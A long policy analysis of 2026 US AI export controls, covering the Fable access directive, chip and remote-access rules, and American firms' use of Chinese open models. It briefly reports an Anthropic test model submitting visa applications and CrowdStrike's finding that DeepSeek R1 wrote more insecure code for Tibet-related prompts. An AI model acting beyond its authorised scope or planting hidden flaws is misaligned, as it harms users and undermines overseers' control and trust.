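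That comparison works better for foreigners inside the United States than for customers abroad, since sending object code out of the country is still an export. But exporting object code sends the program itself across the border, while a model behind an API never crosses it. Distillation also produces only an approximation of the model. The department could change its interpretation, but companies that have relied on the old one for 17 years could fairly expect it to do so through a public rule. The department issued a public rule in November to close a loophole in its chip controls (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*).

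### Whether a rule on military intelligence can cover everyone

Section 744.22 lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the June letter covered every foreign person. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

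Nationality is a poor test of who is really behind an account. The department could argue that a narrower order would therefore not have worked, since Chinese laboratories had used resellers and false identities to reach Claude, and a Russian officer could presumably have posed as a Dutch customer. But the officer could also have posed as an American, so the same argument would justify shutting out Americans, whom the letter left free to use the models.

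The power over emerging technologies is not limited to a list of countries, so it could support a worldwide control. But Congress limited it to technologies that the government identifies through a process involving several departments and public comment. Kessler testified that the letter had no interagency review and argued that is-informed letters do not need one. That may be true of such letters in general, including those BIS has sent to Nvidia about chips for China, but the argument is weaker for a letter that relies on the emerging-technologies power, unless the government had already identified models like these through the required process.

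Under the published rules, the department could probably have required a licence before Anthropic gave its foreign employees access to the weights. Its case for barring foreign customers from the models was much weaker, because it relied on new interpretations of both "release" and the military-intelligence rule. Other provisions would have supported a narrower order. The EAR restrict the support that Americans may give to military-intelligence bodies in listed countries, even when they export nothing. In 2025 BIS warned that providing access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if the access might serve such users in China, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

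Sanctions law would have been hard to use instead. The Treasury already uses emergency powers to restrict certain cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred the use of those powers against "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, tried to bring these arguments to court. It had built its platform on Fable 5, and on 23 June it sued in Washington, asking the judge to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). The complaint argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded the 2018 Act. This was a sensible argument because Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff has to show that officials went beyond the law altogether.

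Legion dropped the suit once access returned. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, warning that every company building on American AI still "faces the same threat of arbitrary disruption". The suit produced no judgment that would prevent another such letter or confirm that it was lawful.

Congress could settle part of the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can regulate. The US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* defines this as a foreign person's access to a controlled item over a network, from somewhere other than where the item is. The commerce secretary would first have to determine that the item's use could pose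 a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill was still waiting in the Senate Banking Committee in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power today. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. If the bill became law, the department would no longer need to call a chat with Fable a "release", but it would still have to show that the model is a controlled item. The secretary would have to keep the relevant committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval. The bill does not resolve Anthropic's main complaints, because it sets no standard of evidence for judging a model and gives a developer no right to a hearing.

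### The review since August

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the start of August and invited companies to the White House to discuss it. An official would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration has not published the framework, so outsiders can't check what a developer has to hand over or what happens when the NSA finds something alarming.

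The June letter also made the voluntary review harder to refuse. Kessler warned in testimony that BIS has "tools at our disposal" against developers that bypass the order's procedure, S&P Global reported. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) had already questioned how voluntary the review could be after what happened to Anthropic. A developer that refuses to take part risks losing its foreign customers overnight, so most will probably cooperate. Their cooperation makes a dangerous model less likely to escape review, but no court has tested the legal basis of the threat they are responding to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone.

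In October, Trump added a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The task force is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

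The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks and discussed no new laws or rules. The task force also plans a system for developers to give early warning of break-ins, jailbreaks and similar incidents. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

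Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, will build the reporting system. He also wrote the four-page memorandum that Judge Lin found unpersuasive. Prompt reports of jailbreaks might have prevented the confusion in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about what Amazon had found. But a company will hesitate to report its failures candidly to an official who has tried to have it blacklisted.

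### What allied governments learned

The June directive made no exception for allies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable's safeguards. The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have given eighteen allies preferential access, but the directive applied the same restrictions to a Canadian hospital as to a Russian intelligence officer.

The immediate damage was modest, since Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models kept working. But businesses that had built Fable into their daily operations lost access to it for 18 days. A cloud service that promises 99.9 per cent availability may fail for less than nine hours a year, and this outage lasted almost fifty times as long. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers usually had no contractual remedy, because the supplier was obeying the law.

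President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. The think tank CEPA added that the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and helped Chinese competitors. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis rejects the view that the shutdown was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe and thinks the US government may have had a legitimate security concern. He is probably right about the motive, since the order also cut off Americans, but losing software would harm a hospital whatever the motive.

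Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, then kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* predicts that strict controls on AI will have a similar effect, and that buyers will accept inferior alternatives because they are "better than nothing".

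Few allies can afford to train their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend cheaper protection, including negotiated guarantees of access, domestic data centres to run models, and open-weight models kept in reserve. A domestic data centre helps when it holds weights that nobody can recall, and the best such weights are now Chinese. One that only relayed requests to Anthropic would not have helped in June. A guarantee of access would have to come from the American government, because Anthropic could not have kept such a promise on 12 June even if it had made one.

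## How far the two industries have separated in chips and cloud computing

A country that keeps open-weight models in reserve still needs chips to run them, and American companies design nearly all of the best chips. China has strong models but is short of chips. Each country therefore depends on the other more in some parts of the industry than in others.

*Bifurcation* is the separation of American and Chinese AI into two sets of chips, clouds, models, rules and customers. It can be complete in one layer and slight in another. Competition alone does not produce it. Airbus and Boeing compete for the same airlines but buy engines from some of the same manufacturers. *Decoupling* means cutting existing ties. It can lead to bifurcation, but a country that loses a supplier and cannot replace it has decoupled without gaining an industry of its own. The two countries could also follow different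 strategies for decades while using identical chips. The consultancy BCG (2026), for example, describes an American strategy of spending heavily on data centres and top models, and a Chinese one of cheap models and rapid adoption.

A layer can be considered effectively split if each side could keep running its existing services and releasing better models at about the present pace for two years without the other's supply, even if some trade continues. If only one side could, the other depends on it. This test needs a time limit because chips bought last year still work this year, and two years is reasonable because Nvidia takes about that long to release a new chip architecture.

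### American chip controls since 2022

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first broad export controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The rules measure a chip by its *total processing performance* (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

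The first rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's computing power but slower links, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed limit in October 2023, so the controls also covered the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about a seventh of the H100's computing power but faster memory, which suits inference. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the controls on chipmaking and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip.

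The Trump administration then changed direction several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold stock and commitments. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's computing power, to vetted Chinese buyers, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue.

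The licensing policy for the H200 took effect on 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). BIS now reviews license applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X also qualifies. The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of shipments to American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of each batch, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS still presumes that it will refuse licenses for more powerful chips.

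Oddly, BIS may approve H200s for a Chinese company's data centre in Shanghai but presumes refusal if the same company wants them in Malaysia. Officials may have thought that American regulators would find it harder to keep track of chips in third countries, though a data centre in Shanghai is hardly easier to inspect.

Permission did not immediately lead to sales. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggesting that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by about the spring of 2026. Beijing's own limits on buying American chips were part of the reason.

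### Chinese chips compared with Nvidia's

The figures below are the makers' specifications or estimates based on them. They give peak speeds, which no chip sustains in practice.

| Chip | TPP | Memory, gigabytes | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 96 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | about 190 | 8.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 |
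| Huawei Ascend 950 (two versions planned for 2026) | 8,000 | 128 or 144 | 1.6 or 4.0 |

By this measure, Huawei's 910C is about four-fifths as powerful as Nvidia's H200 and a third as powerful as its B200. Nvidia has already followed the B200 with the faster B300. Huawei's planned Ascend 950 scores lower than the 910C, although it supports the compact number formats that newer models use.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of its 910C chips and has about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it draws almost four times as much electricity. China can probably supply the power more easily than the chips, since each CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's system.

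Huawei doesn't publish how many AI chips it makes, and outside estimates disagree. Kessler of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year. Bloomberg reported three months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the number for 2025. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, reportedly aimed for 500,000 AI chips in 2026. Output could fall short of both 2026 targets because Chinese factories have to discard many faulty chips.

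Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's 2026 chip output would have about 4 per cent of the total computing power of Nvidia's. But Huawei would only need to meet Chinese demand to free China from dependence, not match Nvidia's worldwide sales.

The H200 policy could make a large difference. If Nvidia shipped a million H200s to American users, it could ship up to 500,000 to China. Those would have as much computing power as about 630,000 Huawei 910Cs, slightly more than Huawei's entire reported target for that chip in 2026.

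Manufacturing limits China's supply of AI chips more than design does. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Many early Ascend chips contained parts that Taiwan's TSMC had made for an intermediary, a supply that TSMC stopped in late 2024. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce, as MiniMax has found.

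### The software that ties developers to each chip

Developers usually write a model in a general framework such as PyTorch, which breaks it into operations like multiplying two tables of numbers. Each operation needs a *kernel*, a small program tuned to a particular chip. Nvidia has offered CUDA, its software for writing and running kernels, since 2007, and most AI code depends on it. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. A developer who switches between them must rewrite the custom kernels, retune how data moves between chips and check that small rounding differences do not spoil a long training run. BCG believes most production code would need such rewriting.

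Inference is easier to move to Chinese chips than training is, because a finished model repeats a fixed set of operations and a fault spoils one answer instead of months of work. For example, the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. Its V4 model, released in April 2026, was optimised for inference on Ascend, but DeepSeek trained it at least partly on Nvidia chips, according to BCG. Graylin reports that Chinese developers have since trained some models on domestic chips.

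If American chips stopped arriving, China could keep its existing services running on Ascend chips and the Nvidia chips it already has. It probably could not keep training new models at the present pace, so it fails the test of separation. American developers do not use Chinese AI chips, so losing access to Huawei's would barely affect them. They do depend on factories in Taiwan and on Chinese materials such as gallium, nearly all of which China produces. Dependence in chips is therefore lopsided, though China is reducing its own from a low base.

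### Renting American chips abroad

Cloud computing looks more separated than chips. BCG finds that domestic companies dominate each country's cloud market and that foreign providers have a negligible share.

Chinese AI developers came to rely on data centres in Southeast Asia. A company in Singapore or Malaysia could buy Nvidia servers, install them locally and rent them to a Chinese developer, so the chips never entered China. The developer's engineers sent their data and code to the servers, ran the training remotely and brought the trained weights back to China.

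The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown data from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur in suitcases full of hard drives, and that their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in Malaysia. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips.

A Chinese company that would have needed a licence to import a chip could generally rent the same chip lawfully without one, because BIS's advisory opinions on the cloud exempted rented computing capacity as well as software (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

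Demand grew large enough to shape Southeast Asia's building boom. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market. In Malaysia alone, investment in data centres and cloud computing reached 123.5 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026) in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*.

Rental also made smuggling harder to detect, because a large order from Singapore or Malaysia no longer looked unusual. American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly arranged $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips. Some of those chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

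### The rule of 19 November 2026

In November, Washington issued a rule to restrict the rental of remote access to chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. Unusually, the bureau also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

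The rule does not ban rental. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the supplier knows that they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main terms:

- The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese.
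- "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several that share work as a unit.
- A data centre that starts serving such customers after it has received its chips also needs a licence, even if it bought them from somebody else.
- Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

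The limit is low, at about 760 H200s or 330 B200s, and Garcia Herrero expects it to cover almost any AI data centre. If the servers in the Malaysian case held H100s, their total was about 38 million TPP, three times the limit. With chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, a data centre just below the limit would need more than ten years to reach the Biden administration's threshold of 10^26 operations. A smaller training run, for a model with M4's 66 billion active weights on 36 trillion tokens, would still take about a year and a half.

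The rule restricts training abroad more severely than inference, which would be easier to fit under the limit. Storing M4's weights at one byte each takes at least 20 H200s, so a site below the threshold could run perhaps thirty copies. A Chinese company could in principle serve customers from many such sites, provided the sites did not balance their loads with one another, which would make them "linked".

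A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers these shipments to carry "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule exempts companies with American headquarters if their suppliers file regular reports, and it also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The first exemption gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google an advantage over local cloud companies in all five countries. Singapore is on the list even though it was a founding member of Pax Silica, the American-led coalition for secure chip supply chains, as a commentary in Caixin Global notes.

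The rule depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in the Malaysian state of Johor on behalf of Alibaba. In such arrangements, the data centre may see only the intermediary's name. BIS expects suppliers to trace ownership, and it can impose import restrictions or new licence rules on countries that tolerate evasion. BIS also suggests that some earlier rentals were already unlawful, a claim that Morrison Foerster calls "contestable".

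### The first effects

Nvidia told partners in Southeast Asia that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). Data centre companies in the region started looking for American customers. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. That 7 per cent fall is small for a market that has lost its main customers. Other customers may be taking up the capacity, or the Chinese contracts may still be running until the February deadline.

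Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If the time between releases were inversely proportional to computing power, doubling the gap would mean that half of Moonshot's computing is abroad. Some of the six months is presumably spent on work that more chips would not speed up, so the true share would be higher. If that work takes two months, the other four would have to stretch to ten, which implies that 60 per cent of its computing is abroad.

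This estimate comes from anonymous sources and describes the worst case. Moonshot may still get licences, rent from smaller sites or find more chips in China. If it expects to disappoint its customers, it also has a reason to blame the US government in advance.

Zhipu's flagship GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion weights, was due in November but had not appeared by the 26th. One source told the same newspaper that the delay was partly due to American defences against distillation, and that the computing restrictions could push the launch into 2027. The delay began before the rule took effect, so it is poor evidence of the rule's effects.

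### Whether the controls hold China back or speed its self-sufficiency

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the November measures as a severe blow to Chinese developers. The gap in computing power supports the view that controls hold China back. The United States has about eight times as much AI computing power as China, according to an analysis by the research group Exponential View that BCG cites. The largest American technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025, against $63 billion in China, so some of the gap reflects spending rather than export controls.

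Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society who spent 35 years in the technology business in China, takes the opposing view that denying China chips "will only accelerate the drive for domestic alternatives". He points out that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three months while the controls were tightening.

Release dates broadly support his claim about the gap. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind Claude Fable 5.1 on general tests. A simple calculation from computing power would predict a much longer lag. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given result every eight months, a country with an eighth of the computing power should be three halvings, or two years, behind.

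The calculation is crude, because American companies divide their chips among several laboratories and use many of them to serve customers. But the difference is large enough to suggest that Chinese developers made up for much of the shortage in other ways. They wrote efficient software, trained on American models' answers and rented American chips abroad. The rented chips probably do not appear in China's share if the analysts counted chips by location. The controls left a large supply open until November, so the narrow gap does not show that chips are unimportant or that controls cannot work.

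The argument about self-sufficiency depends on what limits Chinese chip production. If Huawei could make more chips but lacked buyers, blocking Nvidia would help it by sending it Nvidia's customers. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, blocking Nvidia would do little to raise its output in the short run. The shortages of memory and advanced manufacturing suggest the second case. Graylin himself accepts that the controls on equipment have limited China's chipmakers in the near term, and puts their products one to two generations behind.

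Over a longer period the controls probably do help Huawei. Guaranteed customers bring in money for research, and each developer who ports a model to CANN makes it easier for the next. China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and set up a national investment fund for one in 2014, but its AI companies had little reason to use domestic chips while they could buy better ones from Nvidia. Selling H200s would slow the shift to domestic chips, but it would also give Chinese developers more computing power now. The two readings are therefore compatible, because the controls hold back Chinese model development in the next few years and weaken American leverage later. How soon that leverage weakens depends largely on whether China can make its own advanced lithography machines and memory.

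### Chip proposals in Congress

Many legislators want to write the chip controls into law because the administration has reversed its own policy so often. The Remote Access Security Act, which was still awaiting a Senate vote in August, would give BIS explicit power over rented chips. An earlier proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have required chipmakers to offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. Negotiators dropped it from the annual defence bill in December 2025, but the January policy on the H200 includes a similar condition. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block individual chip sales, much as it can block arms sales. It passed a House committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. In early December 2026, Congress was still considering stricter chip controls for this year's defence bill. The November rule is open for public comment until 19 January 2027,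 and the administration could loosen it without Congress's approval.

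## Open Chinese models, closed American ones, and their shared market

AI models are much easier to move across borders than chips. Most leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an American company can download a Chinese model in an afternoon without paying or contacting the developer. The strongest American models are closed, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. Despite these different business strategies, developers in the two countries compete for many of the same customers.

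### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

In March 2024, when Moonshot's Kimi models were still closed, its founder Yang Zhilin said that if he had a leading model, publishing it would very likely be irrational, and that it was "the laggards who might do that". By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and Yang described openness as partly a belief and partly a market tactic. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) quotes both remarks in a survey of possible motives.

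A trailing developer gives up little revenue by publishing a model that few customers would have paid for. A free model that is nearly as good also limits what the leaders can charge. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 both scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, according to Luong's *Two Loops* (2026). Competition within China also pushes prices down. Chinese companies had registered 820 language models with the Cyberspace Administration by early 2026.

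Chinese developers also have trouble persuading foreigners to send them data. Zhipu kept its flagship model closed in 2024 but switched to open models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, explained that American customers "just don't accept your API" (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Customers who distrust Zhipu's servers can run its open models on their own servers.

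Scarce computing power is a more disputed explanation for why Chinese developers publish their weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets other companies supply the chips needed to serve users, and Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* points out that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve users and train the next model at the same time. Kotasthane and colleagues reject scarcity as the main motive. They argue that Alibaba has more AI chips than any other Chinese company yet has published the most models, and that Chinese cloud companies have had idle inference capacity.

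The comparison with Alibaba is weaker evidence than it appears, because Alibaba rents out computing power and earns money when customers run a free Qwen model on its cloud. Its cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the year to the September 2025 quarter. Moonshot has no cloud business. The idle capacity is also hard to reconcile with MiniMax's complaints about memory and Moonshot's reliance on rented chips abroad, unless the idle chips are the wrong kind or in the wrong place. Scarcity probably matters a good deal to the start-ups and much less to Alibaba.

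The Chinese government encourages this but did not start it. Kotasthane and colleagues find no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough, and think officials came to favour open weights after seeing how the world reacted. Since then the State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". Provincial governments offer vouchers that cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cloud costs of training, and Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half.

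Open weights also serve Beijing's security, according to Cheung and Wang. Ministries, banks and the army can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and no provider can cut them off. Chinese chipmakers can tune their products to a model whose weights they have.

Luong, an analyst at a commission that advises Congress on China, adds that cheap open models spread through factories, warehouses and robots, which produce data about physical work that developers use to improve the next models. American chip controls do little to interrupt this cycle. The argument is plausible for robotics, where good data is scarce, but it depends more on low prices than on openness. A factory in Shenzhen could produce the same data with a closed Chinese model. If it runs downloaded weights instead, the developer gets none of the data unless the factory shares it.

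### Why the best American models stay closed

Yang's reasoning also explains the leading American companies' choices. Customers will pay a premium for their models, and the companies need that revenue to fund the next ones. Luong notes that their advantage rests on training know-how and carefully prepared data as well as on size, so they guard all of it as trade secrets. Keeping a model closed also lets them control how people use it, which matters more as models get better at hacking.

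Both countries, however, have open and closed models. Amazon and Meta publish weights, and OpenAI, Google and Nvidia publish smaller models alongside their main products. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max and later those of its current flagship, Qwen4-Max. Chinese media reported a quarrel inside Alibaba in January 2026 between technical staff, who wanted to publish everything, and managers, who cared more about API revenue. If Yang was right about laggards, more Chinese companies will face this quarrel as their models approach the frontier.

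### How far open-weight models trail

Estimates of the gap range from less than nothing to two years:

| Measure | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Website-coding leaderboard, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, in blind votes by developers | Kimi K3 ahead |
| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | The best open-weight and closed models on general tests | About 3 months |
| AISI's estimate, July 2026 | The best open-weight and closed models in offensive cyber ability | 4 to 7 months |
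| Mahmood's average | Chinese and American models since 2023 | About 7 months |
| Liang's estimate, May 2026 | Chinese and American computing power | About 2 years |

Kimi K3 led the website leaderboard in the same month that it scored less than half as much as the leading American models on ExploitBench. The tests cover different skills, and Chinese developers have concentrated on coding because customers pay for it.

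The measured gap also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka's figure of 93 days counts back from 3 December to the date when a closed model first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. The same method would have given 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and the figure will grow by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. A single measurement taken soon after a big release therefore understates how far open models usually trail, while an average over several years hides recent change.

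Open-weight models and Chinese models are different groups. Qwen4-Max is Chinese but not open-weight, while Amazon's Ergo is an American open-weight model. Published scores also leave out unreleased models. Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie warned in January 2026 that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all.

Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines*, written for the think tank CNAS, that officials should ask what Chinese models can already do, since a model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous whether or not an American one is better. The gap between Chinese and American models may therefore be the wrong thing for a security agency to measure. Businesses think similarly. A company that needs to summarise complaints wants a model that is good enough and cheap.

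### American companies that build on Chinese models

Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company preferred Alibaba's Qwen to ChatGPT for customer service because it was "fast and cheap" (The Wire China, *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off*, 2025). In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party opened an investigation into companies' use of Chinese models. They questioned Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. All three supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff.

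The joint report came out on 20 November. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) give the details of the cases:

- Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
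- Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot. Customers learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.
- DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which sits inside a larger system, could take six months. It could replace most of the others almost immediately.

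Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so these uses would not appear in trade figures. The DoorDash count of 25 families may represent little spending. At the $5,000 minimum for each, the total would be $125,000, a trivial sum for a company of that size, though the true total could be far higher.

The chairmen compare the models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The models do spread in a similar way, and one that somebody has renamed and built into another product is harder to find than a radio mast. But DoorDash's own estimates suggest that removing a model would usually be much easier, and replacing software requires no work on physical towers.

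The committees found that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models. They concluded that people adopt these models because they are cheap, customisable and perform well. They also concluded that much Chinese progress relies on distillation, that Beijing uses open weights to build dependence, and that the risks are growing. They cited a Forbes report that American firms, in turn, earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories.

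Downloads are a rough guide to use. A student who tries five models counts five times, while Airbnb may download one model and use it for millions of conversations. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, measures use more directly. In its study of 100 trillion tokens, the share going to Chinese open models rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged about 13 per cent over the year. These shares probably overstate Chinese models' place in the whole market, because OpenRouter attracts people who compare models and its data excludes large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

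The report makes twelve recommendations. The committees want the government to support American open-weight models, test Chinese ones systematically and set a standard for recording where a model came from. Suppliers would list the models inside a product in an "AI bill of materials". The committees would bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, but they do not propose to stop commercial uses such as Airbnb's use of Qwen.

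### Which risks remain on American servers

John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, said the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities that put Americans' data and businesses at risk", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. He also mentioned censorship. Running the weights on American servers addresses only some of these problems.

Sending data to China is the risk a company can most easily avoid. In 2025 the Select Committee called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", CyberScoop reported. The concern is reasonable, because China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. But the software around the weights determines where data is sent, and when an American company runs both the software and the weights, the developer receives no data. The House committees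 accept that this substantially reduces the risk.

Censorship stays in the weights of Chinese models because developers put it there during training. Chinese rules require public AI services to reflect "socialist core values". In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. Remler finds that each new generation of Chinese models follows the Communist Party's line more closely.

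A company with the weights can train much of this out. The American search company Perplexity did so with R1 in February 2025, using about 40,000 prompts on some 300 censored topics, but it had to know which topics to look for. How much any remaining bias matters depends on the job. It hardly matters in software that sorts lunch orders, but a travel company's assistant may have to say which country Taipei is in.

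Hidden behaviour is harder to assess. CrowdStrike tested for it in November 2025 by running the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model on its own and asking for code. About 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws when the request contained nothing political, compared with 27 per cent when it mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that the increase might be an unintended side effect of training the model to treat certain subjects as bad, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted the flaws.

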